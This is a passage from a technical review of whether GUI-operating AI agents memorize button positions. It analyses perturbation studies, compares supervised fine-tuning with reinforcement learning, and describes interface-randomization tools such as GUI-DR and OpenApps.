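### Shrinking and shuffling web pages

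Wang and colleagues altered whole web pages while keeping the target visible. They took 390 steps from Mind2Web, a dataset of recorded web tasks with saved pages, and made three versions of each screenshot. One shows the page at 70% zoom, another has its buttons in random order and a new visual style, and the last has smaller text in roughly the same layout. A person checked every step and discarded those where the target was ambiguous or badly marked in any version.

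The three models were Qwen2.5-VL-7B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and GTA1-7B, all built on the same base and tested without further training. Each was tested with and without written reasoning, and with instructions that either named the target or described it relative to a neighbouring element. This gave twelve comparisons for each type of alteration, and 4,680 pairs of predictions in total. The relative descriptions were much harder for all three models.

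The simplest way to compare two versions is to subtract one hit rate from the other, but this can hide a lot of movement. Let $b$ be the number of hits that became misses, $c$ the number of misses that became hits, and $n$ the number of pairs. Then

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{n}, \qquad \text{net loss} = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

If an alteration makes 100 correct clicks wrong and 100 wrong clicks correct, the net loss is zero although 200 outcomes have changed. Wang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs that stayed the same, to check whether $b$ and $c$ differ by more than chance would allow. The totals below add up their results for the three models.

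| Alteration | Hits lost ($b$) | Hits gained ($c$) | Flip rate | Net loss | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 points | 9 of 12 |
| Shuffled order and new style | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 points | 1 of 12 |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 points | 0 of 12 |

Wang and colleagues take the zoom result as a sign that the models store absolute positions at a fixed scale. But when instructions named the target, the models still hit between 83.6% and 89.2% of targets at 70% zoom, down from between 86.9% and 92.8%. A model that relied entirely on remembered points should have missed nearly all of them, because if the page shrinks towards its top-left corner, a button 500 pixels from that corner moves by 150 pixels.

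Poor aim could cause a loss of this size. Zooming out to 70% shrinks a button to 49% of its area. Suppose a button is 30 pixels high and a model's vertical error has a standard deviation of 6 pixels around the button's centre. The model clicks within the button's height 98.8% of the time. If the button shrinks to 21 pixels and the error stays the same, this falls to 92.0%. The numbers are invented, but they show that accuracy can drop by about 7 points even if the model has not memorized the layout. Zooming out also makes small text harder to read.

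Shuffling the buttons should be the better test because it can move a target without shrinking it. A model that had memorized positions should have done much worse after the shuffle, but these models lost only 1.2 points on balance. That small loss may still be real, since twelve separate tests with 390 pairs each can easily miss an effect of that size.

The number of hits lost after shuffling puts a rough limit on how much the models relied on fixed positions. If a share $h$ of their original hits came from remembered points, and shuffling moved a share $q$ of the targets clear of their old places, then shuffling should destroy about $h \times q$ of the hits. The models lost 378 of their roughly 3,250 original hits, or 12%. If half of the targets moved, $h$ could be at most about 23%, and only if every lost hit was due to a remembered position. The models also lost 8% of their hits on the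 smaller-text version, which hardly moved anything. Subtracting that loss as background lowers the estimate of $h$ to around 7%.

The weak point of this calculation is $q$, because Wang and colleagues do not report how many targets moved or how far. If most stayed near their old places, the limit would be much looser. They also changed the style and the order together, so we cannot tell which caused a given flip.

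Many flips probably have nothing to do with position. The flip rate was 10.7% on small-text pages, not far below the 14.9% on shuffled pages, so these models seem to be unstable under almost any change to a page. The alterations also corrected nearly as many clicks as they spoiled, which memorized positions don't explain unless the alterations often happened to move targets to where the model expects them.

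Wang and colleagues didn't count how often the agent clicked on whatever had replaced the target at its old location. Comparing the number of misses that landed there with the number expected by chance would show more clearly than the hit rates do whether the agent knows the position or the element.

### Do commercial models favour certain positions?

The models in these visual tests were all open, and none had more than 8 billion parameters. In *GUI-PRIMITIVES*, Jahin and Parvez (2026) tested 19 models, including seven commercial ones, the strongest being Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5. Most are general models, so the results mainly concern the expectations a model has before fine-tuning on a particular program.

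The benchmark has 994 items in pairs. Both items in a pair use the same screenshot and reference element, but the relation differs, for example "left of" an icon in one and "right of" it in the other, so the correct target differs too. A model that always picks the same spot on a given screen can get at most one of the two right.

Fifteen of the 19 models, including the Claude models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, did better on "left of" than on "right of". The difference averaged 17 percentage points across all 19. Jahin and Parvez hypothesize that the models have learned a convention of Western software, which puts many of its main controls on the left.

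A scaling error could also create a preference for the left. Commercial services often shrink a large screenshot before the model receives it, and the model then answers in the coordinates of the smaller image. Unless those coordinates are scaled back up, every click lands too far towards the top-left corner. Jahin and Parvez found this problem and rescaled the coordinates, but some errors may remain. These errors should also favour "above" over "below", but the models leaned slightly towards "below", so I doubt that faulty scaling explains the whole bias.

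The hypothesis about software conventions is harder to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that their three models did better with targets on the right than on the left. One of the three, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was tested in both studies. If a general expectation about the left side were responsible, the bias toward the left should have appeared on web pages too. The direction of the bias may depend on the particular screens.

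The models also didn't ignore the instruction and always choose the same side. Of the clicks that landed on one of the two candidate elements, 97% were correct for "left of" and 72% for "right of". A model that always clicked the left candidate would score close to 0% for "right of". The greater problem was that 83% of the clicks on these left-and-right items landed on neither candidate.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall accuracy, at only 31%. On a human-checked subset, 62 of its 185 clicks landed on a candidate, and 60 of those were correct. GPT-5 improved from 30% to 87% when the researchers put numbered marks on the two candidates and let it answer with a number. The model could often tell which element the instruction meant but couldn't locate it on the unmarked screen, which is almost the reverse of layout memorization.

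Jahin and Parvez also tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B could succeed without the right screenshot. It scored 22.0% normally, 6.5% with a blank image and 14.8% with a screenshot from a different item. They take the drops as a sign that the benchmark requires the image, but the model kept about two thirds of its score with the wrong screenshot, which suggests that it often relied on position. This is probably because 704 of the 994 items use the benchmark's own artificial screens, which all have a toolbar at the top, a list on the left and a grid in the middle, so one screenshot gives a fair idea of where things are in another. The model could have picked up this layout from the wrong screenshot, without remembering anything from training.

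In the DigiWorld trials of April 2026, D'Oro and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro on complete tasks. Stronger models have since overtaken all three. They compared pairs of trials that differed in only one respect and averaged the absolute change in success rate. For Claude, changing the visual theme shifted the success rate by an average of 16 percentage points, and changing the starting screen shifted it by 14.

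Some of that is sampling noise. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task, two batches of 20 attempts will differ by about 13 percentage points on average even when nothing has changed. The alterations also weren't designed to move a button on an otherwise identical screen. A theme can change the spacing as well as colours and fonts, while a new starting screen can require extra steps.

The comparison with the blind script is more informative. The script had the exact positions that had worked before but completed less than a sixth as many DigiWorld tasks as Claude Opus 4.6. Since the apps were also new, most of Claude's successes must have depended on what was on the screen.

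## Is imitation to blame, and does reinforcement learning avoid the problem?

Training by imitation can make an agent depend on the interface it trained on. But some agents trained by imitation still perform well when the interface changes, and some trained by reinforcement learning (RL) don't. To isolate the effect of imitation, researchers have to compare a model before and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The broadest such comparison used text commands instead of screens.

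### Renaming the commands

Gu and colleagues tested agents that act by writing short commands, such as "click" followed by the name of a product option. Their method, the Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation (PIPE), renames the commands but keeps the tasks, the observations and the effect of each command the same. They tested the agents in 16 environments from two benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentGym, using the original names, synonyms ("press" for "click") and meaningless symbols. The prompt lists the new names and explains what each command does, so an agent that uses the explanations should still be able to do the tasks.

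AgentLM-14B, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on recordings from AgentBench, scored 61.2 on the shopping environment WebShop with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms, and 3.1 with symbols. Three GPT models without this fine-tuning lost only about one point on average across the six AgentBench environments, although one of them, GPT-5 mini, fell from 36.2 to 1.3 on WebShop when symbols replaced the names. The GPT models are an imperfect control, because the right comparison for AgentLM would be Llama 2 before fine-tuning.

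The AgentGym half of the study has a better control because Gu and colleagues tested each of its four open models, which have 4 to 14 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the four models' average score in four of the ten environments, with the two kinds of renaming averaged together.

| Environment | Before SFT, original names | Before SFT, renamed | After SFT, original names | After SFT, renamed |
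|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 31.6 | 32.1 | 45.6 | 26.7 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 50.4 | 44.6 | 83.5 | 57.3 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 16.2 | 12.6 | 86.9 | 76.4 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 62.5 | 57.5 | 67.5 | 61.8 |

In ALFWorld, fine-tuning raised the models' score by 14 points with the old names but lowered it with the new ones. In WebShop, the models kept most of a 70-point gain with the new names, although AgentLM's performance had collapsed on a version of the same environment. Over all ten AgentGym environments, renaming lowered scores by an average of 1.9 points before fine-tuning and 8.1 points after it. ALFWorld and SciWorld account for more than half of the drop after fine-tuning.

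The failures look like habit. In the shop with renamed commands, a fine-tuned agent wrote "click", received an invalid-command error with an instruction to use "press", and then wrote "click" again.

To measure this preference, Gu and colleagues let agents use either name, with identical effects. If an agent uses the original name $n_{\text{ori}}^{(k)}$ times and the synonym $n_{\text{syn}}^{(k)}$ times in task $k$, its Interface Reliance over $K$ tasks is

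$$\mathrm{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln\frac{n_{\text{ori}}^{(k)}+1}{n_{\text{syn}}^{(k)}+1}\right)$$

This is the geometric mean of the ratios, with 1 added to each count to avoid division by zero. A value of 1 means no preference. An agent that wrote the old name nine times and the new one once in every task would score 5. Each agent took the test twice, with the order of the names swapped, in case it favoured whichever came first.

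In AgentBench's ALFWorld, two AgentLM models had Interface Reliance scores of 15.5 and 9.9, while two models without the fine-tuning scored 0.96 and 1.23. But in WebShop, where renaming had severely hurt AgentLM's performance, the two AgentLM models scored only 1.00 and 0.93. They may have used both names equally, or hardly used either, since an agent that uses neither also scores 1. A low Interface Reliance therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will perform well after names are changed.

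The amount of training also matters, but more training does not steadily increase or reduce brittleness. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for eight passes through the data, its score on a database environment at first rose with the original names and fell with the new ones, but the score with new names recovered later in training. A developer who stopped early because the score with the original names looked good could have picked one of the more brittle versions.

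Gu and colleagues attribute the differences between environments to how much practice an agent gets with each command. ALFWorld and SciWorld have many commands, so each appears in relatively few recordings. SQLGym has one command and many recordings, and renaming had almost no effect on the fine-tuned models there. Their explanation is plausible, but an agent with one command also has fewer chances to use a wrong name, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

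Gu and colleagues wrote in their preprint that this kind of fine-tuning "substantially amplifies" reliance on interface shortcuts. In the abstract published at the ICML 2026 conference, they used milder wording that fits their results better: fine-tuning "can amplify" such reliance, with sharp falls in "several environments".

PIPE changes the names of commands but not the layout of the interface. An agent that keeps writing "click" after that command has been renamed resembles one that keeps clicking an empty corner, and an agent that writes coordinates as text might memorize digits in much the same way. But an experiment on command names can't establish that this happens.

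### Finding a button by its neighbour

The three models that Wang and colleagues tested on web pages work from screenshots and share one base model. The models' results with relational instructions, such as "click on the button above Email", are the most cited evidence that SFT harms an agent's understanding of layout and that RL repairs it. To follow such an instruction, an agent has to find Email and then look above it, because the instruction doesn't name the target.

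| Model | Training added to the base | Named targets hit | Relational targets hit | Relational loss at 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 86.9% | 45.0% | 4.9 points |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | SFT and preference training on GUI data | 91.0% | 35.0% | 5.4 points |
| GTA1-7B | The same, then RL with a reward for each correct click | 92.8% | 65.8% | 7.9 points |

Training on GUI data improved UI-TARS-1.5 on named targets but made it worse on relational ones. RL then raised GTA1's performance well above the base model's. The differences are too large to be sampling noise, since the 95% confidence intervals for the relational scores don't overlap.

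The models also differed in their training data. UI-TARS-1.5 learned from about 50 billion tokens of GUI material through further pre-training, SFT and preference training (which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers), though its developers haven't published the full recipe. GTA1's RL stage introduced five more datasets as well as a new objective.

The models also answered in different formats. Qwen had to call a function that offered many kinds of action, while GTA1 only had to return one point, and its prompt described it as an expert at locating elements. Written reasoning reduced UI-TARS-1.5's penalty for relational instructions from 63.3 points to 48.7, but it made GTA1 worse on every kind of instruction. The scores in the table average over trials with and without reasoning, so they partly depend on how well each model's reasoning format suited it.

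Another experiment comes close to holding the data constant. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned UI-TARS-1.5 by SFT on 25,000 examples from the same five datasets that GTA1 used for RL. Its average hit rate on unaltered pages went from 63.3% to 62.9%, so the new data alone doesn't seem to explain GTA1's improvement. But they used rank-8 LoRA, which adjusts so few parameters that the model may not have been able to learn much by any training method.

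A relational score also doesn't measure layout memorization, because a model that has memorized no positions could still do badly by misunderstanding "above". The loss at 70% zoom is closer to a test of fixed positions. GTA1 lost more points there than the other two models, but it also started with a higher score. As a share of its original score, it lost 12%, against 11% for the base model and 15% for UI-TARS-1.5. RL made GTA1 much better at using neighbouring elements, but there is little sign that it also made the model less sensitive to a change of scale.

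### What a reward changes

RL differs from imitation in ways that could matter. SFT trains a model to reproduce the digits of the recorded click coordinates, whereas a click reward accepts any point inside the button. An RL agent also learns from its own attempts, including its mistakes, so it can discover that a habit fails.

Most RL experiments on GUI agents use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ receives the advantage

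$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If six of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 0.58 and each failure about −1.73.

If an agent always clicks the remembered corner in an editor where Save never moves, all eight attempts succeed, every reward equals the mean, and every numerator is 0. (Programmers usually add a tiny number to $\sigma$ so that the division still works.) Training then doesn't move the agent towards a different rule. On a fixed layout, a reward can't distinguish a position rule from a meaning rule any better than the SFT loss can. The game agents of Langosco and colleagues learned from rewards alone, and they still ran to where the coin had always been.

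RL may still make a model forget less of what it already knows. *Continual GUI Agents* argues that this is because the model learns from answers it already tends to produce, and because GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. However, in a preliminary comparison on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, *CGL* (2026) found that SFT learned a new GUI task quickly while GRPO adapted more slowly.

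### Moving the icons in a simulator

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) compares SFT and RL on screens where the icons change position. Its simulator generates a tree of 231 pages linked by clickable icons. The icons are unusual pictures with random names, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about software. A typical task is to get from page 0 to page 6.

The researchers divided the tree into five sections and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in up to two stages. SFT used demonstrations of routes through two sections, plus the single-step links of all five. RL then trained the SFT model on two other sections. They reserved the last section for testing.

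They tried two forms of RL. In single-turn RL, the model receives a prepared history and chooses one action. It earns separate rewards for choosing the right type of action, clicking inside the right icon, naming the icon correctly in its explanation and using the correct format. In multi-turn RL, the model navigates by itself and earns a reward of 1 only if it reaches the target page.

| Accuracy | SFT | SFT, then single-turn RL | SFT, then multi-turn RL |
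|---|---|---|---|
| Training sections | 98.9% | 97.6% | 67.3% |
| Test section | 55.5% | 63.1% | 63.3% |
| Test section, icons moved | 36.2% | 40.3% | 42.8% |
| Test section, new icon pictures | 32.9% | 34.0% | 34.2% |
| Test section, new icon names | 32.0% | 32.1% | 32.7% |

Both forms of RL did better than SFT on the test section, and they stayed ahead when the icons moved. But the move lowered overall accuracy by similar amounts, 19 points after SFT, 23 after single-turn RL and 20 after multi-turn RL. Multi-turn RL had a clearer advantage on multi-step routes, where it kept 40% of its original accuracy, compared with 29% for SFT.

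Remembered coordinates don't easily explain these losses. Accuracy on single steps hardly changed when the icons moved. It stayed at 64.6% after SFT and went from 69.9% to 70.5% after multi-turn RL, so the models could evidently still find an icon in a new place. Moving the icons hurt performance only on longer routes. New pictures and names did more harm than new positions, and almost eliminated the advantage of RL. This makes sense, because the names and pictures were the only clues to where an icon led.

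The RL models also had more training data. They trained on four sections in total, while the SFT model trained on routes from only two. Single-turn RL alone involved about 99,500 attempts, on top of the 60,864 examples used for SFT. The natural control would be a model trained by SFT on all four sections. Without it, it is unclear how much of the eight-point gain on the test section came from the reward.

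A separate result does suggest that imitation makes models rigid. The researchers started single-turn RL from models that had made one to five passes through the SFT data. The model with one pass began with lower rewards but learned faster and ended with the highest. They conclude that longer imitation gives a model habits that are hard to change with RL.

The ranking was the same on real software, but the gaps were small. After further training on 24,000 real-world examples, the agents completed 12.9% (SFT), 14.7% (single-turn RL) and 15.5% (multi-turn RL) of AndroidWorld, a benchmark with 116 kinds of phone task, so multi-turn RL led SFT by about three tasks.

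### From new details to new apps

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents*, studied how far the benefits of RL extend beyond the training tasks. They also used AndroidWorld, because it can generate many instances of a task from one template. For example, "Enter a new contact" is a template, and filling in a particular name and phone number makes an instance. Their benchmark, AndroidWorld-Generalization, tests agents on three kinds of tasks not seen in training: new instances of familiar templates, new templates in familiar apps, and tasks in new apps.

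They started with UI-TARS-7B-SFT, a model already trained by imitation, and trained it further with GRPO, giving a reward only at the end of a task. Their best-known result is a gain of 26.1 percentage points on unseen instances, from 23.0% to 49.1%. It comes from a longer run scored on all 116 templates. To compare the three tests fairly, they stopped each run after 500 updates.

| What is new in the test | Test instances | Gain from RL after 500 updates |
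|---|---|---|
| Details of the task | 234 | 21.8 points |
| The task template | 54 | 15.7 points |
| The app | 48 | 8.3 points |

PPO, a different RL algorithm, gave gains of 17.1, 15.7 and 8.3 points, so the pattern isn't specific to GRPO. Performance on new templates and apps levelled off early while success on the training tasks kept rising. The agent kept learning, but what it learned applied mainly to the tasks and apps it trained on.

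The 8.3-point gain on new apps is only four more completed tasks out of 48, and half of the test templates come from one recipe app. New apps have new functions and vocabulary as well as new layouts, so an agent could fail in them without having memorized any positions. Gu, Jiang and colleagues also didn't give the same model further SFT on the same tasks, so their experiment shows a limit of RL but not whether SFT would have done worse.

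A little training in the new apps helped. With eight training instances per app and 50 more updates, training a separate model for each app raised the test completion rate by 10.4 percentage points, or five tasks. Training one model on all five apps together raised it by 6.3 points.

In *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) kept the user's goal the same and changed only the app, across 52 Android apps. This removes the difficulty of a new kind of task, though the apps can still differ in more than layout. They found that success in the original app didn't transfer reliably for the 13 agents they tested.

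### Paying an agent to spread its guesses

*Continual GUI Agents* argues that the usual RL rewards may lead an agent to over-adapt to the coordinates and element sizes of its current task, because they compare its answer only with the correct position on the current screen. The proposed remedy, GUI-Anchoring in Flux (GUI-AiF), gives an extra reward when the agent's guesses differ from one another.

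For each instruction, the agent draws $N = 4$ boxes where the target might be. If $c_i$ is the centre of box $i$ and $\bar{c}$ is the average of the four centres, the reward for varied positions is

$$R_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert c_i-\bar{c}\rVert^2$$

Four guesses at the same point earn 0, and four at the corners of a square 20 units wide earn 200. A second reward, $R_r$, treats each box as a bell-shaped distribution whose spread depends on the box's width and height, and averages the statistical distance between every pair. It grows when the boxes differ in place or size. Training adds a weighted sum of the two to the ordinary advantage:

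$$A_i + \alpha R_p + \gamma R_r$$

All four guesses get the same bonus, whether right or wrong, so only $A_i$ favours the correct ones. The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ must therefore be small enough that accuracy still matters.

The researchers tested GUI-AiF by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on phone, desktop and web screens in turn. They compared it with three other methods. SeeClick, which writes coordinates, and the region-marking method of *GUI-Actor* both use SFT. GUI-G² uses RL and rewards a predicted box for how well it matches the target's position and area. The table gives average accuracy on ScreenSpot, which covers all three platforms.

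| Method | After phone screens only | After phone, desktop and web screens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| SeeClick (SFT) | 42.3% | 66.4% |
| *GUI-Actor* (SFT) | 61.0% | 75.0% |
| GUI-G² (RL) | 72.2% | 77.1% |
| GUI-G² with GUI-AiF (RL) | 78.1% | 81.7% |

The column for phone screens is among the best evidence that SFT is riskier than RL on narrow data. The models started from the same base and trained on the same datasets in the same order. After SFT on phones alone, SeeClick lost 30 points and GUI-Actor lost 11, while ordinary RL caused no loss. On text elements in web pages, SeeClick fell from 80.9% to 20.4%. The test didn't record whether the agents clicked where phone buttons usually are, so the drops could come from a general loss of earlier abilities rather than from memorized positions.

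Output format also mattered. After all three stages, the two SFT methods were 8.6 points apart, while GUI-Actor was only 2.1 points behind ordinary RL. After training on ordinary screens and then high-resolution ones, SeeClick and GUI-G² both scored 16.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, barely above the untrained model's 16.1%, while GUI-AiF reached 19.0%.

GUI-AiF improves scores on these benchmarks, but the gains are weak evidence for the claim about fixed coordinates. If reliance on fixed coordinates were the main weakness of ordinary RL, the reward for varied positions should have helped by itself. Used alone, that reward gave 76.9% on ScreenSpot and the reward for varied regions gave 76.4%, both slightly below GUI-G² with neither. The score improved only when the two were combined. Removing the penalty for moving away from the starting model lowered it again to 77.1%, so the gain depended on restraining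 the model as well as on varying its guesses. The tests changed platform and resolution, but the researchers leave redesigned apps to future work.

### The loss, the data or both

Imitation isn't enough to produce layout memorization. Cheng and colleagues' cropping test included two models trained by SFT, OS-Genesis-8B and Aguvis-7B, and only OS-Genesis-8B kept clicking its old points. Imitation isn't necessary either, since the coin-seeking game agents learned a position rule through reinforcement learning. With either method, a model can rely on a position rule only if the rule works on the training data. Ishmam and Marino's agents, which became brittle after fine-tuning on a single version of a site, are consistent with this.

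The loss still affects how much harm narrow data does. According to *GuirlVG* (2025), on three grounding benchmarks RL with about 2,000 examples outperformed SFT methods trained on orders of magnitude more data. Together with the phone-screen result, this suggests that RL makes better use of what a model learned about interfaces in pretraining, while SFT more easily overwrites it.

But better demonstrations can narrow the gap between SFT and RL. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) reports that after SFT on the paper's own high-quality data, RL added between 0 and 5.5 points, depending on the model and the test. It added considerably more after SFT on other datasets. The researchers suspect that good demonstrations had already removed many of the errors RL would otherwise correct.

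The most likely cause is therefore the combination of unvaried screens, which make a position rule possible, and SFT, which does little to stop a model from adopting one. The evidence for the role of the data is stronger, because that role follows from the mathematics of both training methods. It is uncertain how much the choice of method adds, because most of the comparisons also changed the data, the output format or the number of training steps.

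A cleaner test would start from one model and train four copies, two by SFT and two by RL. In each pair, one copy would train with every button in a fixed place, and the other with the same buttons in many places. Researchers would then move the buttons again and count clicks on the old positions. If both fixed-layout copies clicked the old positions and neither of the others did, the training data would be the main cause. If only the fixed-layout SFT copy clicked them, imitation would be much more to blame.

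## How is an interface randomized for training?

Interface randomization moves, resizes and restyles the elements on training screens so that an agent can no longer find them there by memorizing their positions. The idea comes from robotics, where researchers call it domain randomization.

### Random textures on a robot's table

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network on simulated images to locate objects on a real table. Simulated images never look quite like real ones, so they varied the simulator's images widely, rather than making them more realistic, so that a real table might look to the network like one more variation. For every training image, they randomized the positions of the objects, the texture of every surface (flat colours, gradients and checker patterns), the lights, the camera angle and the number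 of distracting objects.

On 480 webcam photographs, the networks located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. A robot using two of them picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Each kind of variation in training mainly reduced errors caused by that same kind of variation in the photographs. When the training images had no distracting objects, the average error on photographs that contained them rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. With 10,000 training images, accuracy also dropped sharply when the simulator used fewer than 1,000 different textures.

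Randomizing object positions raises the error of a fixed answer, but it didn't always stop the network from ignoring the image. Tobin and colleagues mention a common failure in which the network predicted that every object was at the centre of the table, a sensible guess if it isn't using the image. They avoided this by training in smaller steps.

### Averaging over altered screens

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) describes an image as the result of relevant properties, such as an object's pose, and irrelevant ones, such as its texture. Training averages the loss over random values of both. If the correct answer doesn't depend on the irrelevant properties, this encourages the network to ignore them.

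A button's colour usually meets that condition, but its position doesn't, because the correct click moves with the button. The loss for interfaces therefore has to alter the answer along with the screen. If $\phi$ is an alteration drawn at random from a set of possible ones, the SFT loss becomes

$$L_{\text{rand}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[\ln \pi_\theta(\phi(a_i) \mid g_i, \phi(o_i))\big]$$

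Here $\phi(o_i)$ is the altered screen, $\phi(a_i)$ is the recorded action redirected to the target's new position, and the goal $g_i$ is unchanged. In RL, the corresponding objective is to maximize the average return over many simulated environments, according to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021). An RL agent has no recorded click to move, but a reward for clicking the right place must still use the button's new position.

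In the example of a button with ten possible places, suppose a developer keeps the original screens, where the button never moves, and adds an equal number of copies with the button in a random one of the ten places. The button is now in its usual place 55% of the time, and the lowest loss a position-only rule can reach rises from 0 to 1.68 nats. Learning the usual place now removes only 27% of the starting loss of 2.30 nats, instead of all of it, and the model has to look at the screen to remove the rest.

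### One button's way through GUI-DR

Wang and colleagues released GUI-DR, the program that made their altered web pages, so that others can use it to produce training data. It starts from the saved pages in Mind2Web. Each page is an archive that contains the text, images and style sheets, so a browser can display it without visiting the website.

Suppose one of these pages is 1,280 by 800 pixels and has a toolbar at the top right with Share, Print and Save buttons, in that order. Each button is 100 pixels wide and 30 high, with 10-pixel gaps between them. The centre of Save is at pixel (1203, 40), which is the familiar (940, 50) on the 1,000-by-1,000 grid.

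GUI-DR opens the page in an automated browser, then zooms out, shrinks the text or changes the style. To shrink the text, it multiplies font sizes by 0.8, with a minimum of 11, and loosens the rules that cut off overflowing text. To change the style, it injects a style sheet with a theme such as neobrutalism (heavy borders and flat colours) or glassmorphism (translucent panels), and shuffles elements in the page's code.

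Suppose the style alteration changes the order to Save, Share, Print. The program must then find the Save button again and measure its new box, because a theme with thicker borders can change a button's size as well as its position. The table shows where Save ends up if the theme doesn't change its size, and where two kinds of zoom would put it.

| Version of the page | Save button, left to right | Save button, top to bottom | Centre on the 1,000 grid |
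|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1153–1253 | 25–55 | (940, 50) |
| Shuffled | 933–1033 | 25–55 | (768, 50) |
| 70% zoom, page shrinks towards the top left | 807–877 | 18–39 | (658, 35) |
| 70% zoom, toolbar stays at the right edge | 1191–1261 | 18–39 | (958, 35) |

Next, GUI-DR writes two instructions from templates. The direct one is "Click on 'Save' button". For the relational one, it finds the nearest clickable element and works out the target's direction from it. On the original page this gives "the button to the right of Print", but after the shuffle it gives "the button to the left of Share". Finally, it takes a screenshot and stores it with the box and both instructions.

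Wang and colleagues filtered the training data by having a larger open model, Holo2-30B-A3B, attempt the examples and using its answers to reject bad ones. Presumably an example survived only if Holo2's click landed in the target's box. This is an easy way to catch wrong boxes and hidden buttons, but it may also remove some of the most useful examples, because the filter would favor layouts that match Holo2's own expectations about where buttons go. If Holo2 finds 95% of buttons in their usual places and 70% of those in unusual places, a set that began with equal numbers of each will end up with only 42% in unusual places.

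The full training set has 24,935 examples, in a mix of one original, five style versions, one zoomed version and one with smaller text. Fine-tuning UI-TARS-1.5-7B on this set did not improve the model.

GUI-DR edits the page before the browser draws it. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) distinguishes this kind of change from data augmentation, which alters only the finished image. Augmentation is easier because it works on any screenshot, including those from programs whose code is unavailable. But an ordinary crop or colour filter can't swap two buttons and adjust the rest of the layout to fit.

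### What each alteration can prevent

The alterations work against different kinds of memorization.

| Alteration | Memorized coordinates | Memorized element order | Memorized page structure | Memorized steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, fonts and themes | Hardly affected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Shuffled elements | Fail if the target moves | Fails | Partly fails | Mostly unaffected |
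| Zoom | Fail, but predictably | Mostly unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Device and icon placement | Fail | Often fails | Sometimes fails | Mostly unaffected |
| Whole front end | Fail | Fails | Fails | Fail if the workflow changes |

Shuffling seems to be the most direct way to keep an agent from relying on remembered positions, but its effect depends heavily on how far elements can move. A random shuffle of $n$ buttons leaves any given button in place with probability $1/n$, so Save would keep its position in a third of the shuffled three-button toolbars. Save would also always remain in the toolbar, so an agent could still remember to go to the top right and read only three labels there. That may be a reasonable habit, but it would fail if a redesign moved the toolbar to the bottom.

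A single zoom level is even easier to memorize, because an agent could store one position for normal pages and another for pages with small text. Drawing the zoom at random from a wide range would make this harder. GUI-DR has one zoom level and one reduction in text size, whereas Tobin and colleagues needed about 1,000 textures. The comparison is loose, because a pretrained GUI model has already been trained on highly varied data and their network had much less prior training. Still, it suggests that a few fixed alterations may only give a model a few more layouts to memorize.

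Changing the device or the arrangement of icons, as Lee and colleagues did on Android phones, moves targets across a larger area. Replacing the whole front end, as Ishmam and Marino did to make six versions of each website, can also change the code and the steps a task requires. Some developers generate new websites. For example, *AutoWebWorld* (2026) builds them from explicit lists of states and the actions that connect them.

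### When appearance is a setting

Saved pages limit what a developer can change, because the program behind the page is missing. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead provides six working apps built for variation: a calendar, a messenger, a map, a to-do list, a shop and a code editor. A text file sets each app's appearance and content. The calendar's file, for instance, contains the main colour, fonts, button roundness and padding, spacing, input field hints and list of events. Changing a few lines produces another version of the same working calendar.

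The apps run on one ordinary processor, and each copy needs less than 10 megabytes of memory, so a developer can run many versions in parallel. To check whether the agent succeeded, the software compares the app's final data with the required result, rather than comparing clicks with a recording. If the task is to add "Buy milk" to the to-do list, it checks that the final list exactly matches the expected one. This works wherever the Add button is, so an RL agent could train on thousands of versions without anyone recalculating the correct clicks.

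Ullrich and colleagues have so far used the apps only for testing, and they propose training on them as future work. They ran more than 10,000 trials with seven models on 15 simple tasks, using eight variations of the apps, such as a dark theme, a hard-to-read font, German text and misleading descriptions. The average success of Kimi-VL-3B, a small open model, ranged from 4% to 63% depending on the variation. UI-TARS-1.5-7B did noticeably worse with the dark theme. Larger commercial models were also sensitive to the variations on individual tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet's success at sending a message ranged from 20% to 75%, and GPT-4o's from 0% to 42%, though newer models have since replaced both.

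These results are a reason to vary colours and content in training, but they aren't evidence of layout memorization. None of the eight variations is designed to rearrange the controls, and the calendar's file has settings for spacing and width but none for the order of elements. To use OpenApps to train agents not to rely on memorized positions, a developer would have to add such a setting to the apps' Python code.

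Ullrich and colleagues suggest dividing the interface versions between training and testing so that the two sets don't share key correlations. For example, if the two sets have different colours but the same arrangement of buttons, an agent that has memorized the arrangement will still pass the test.

### How an altered page goes wrong

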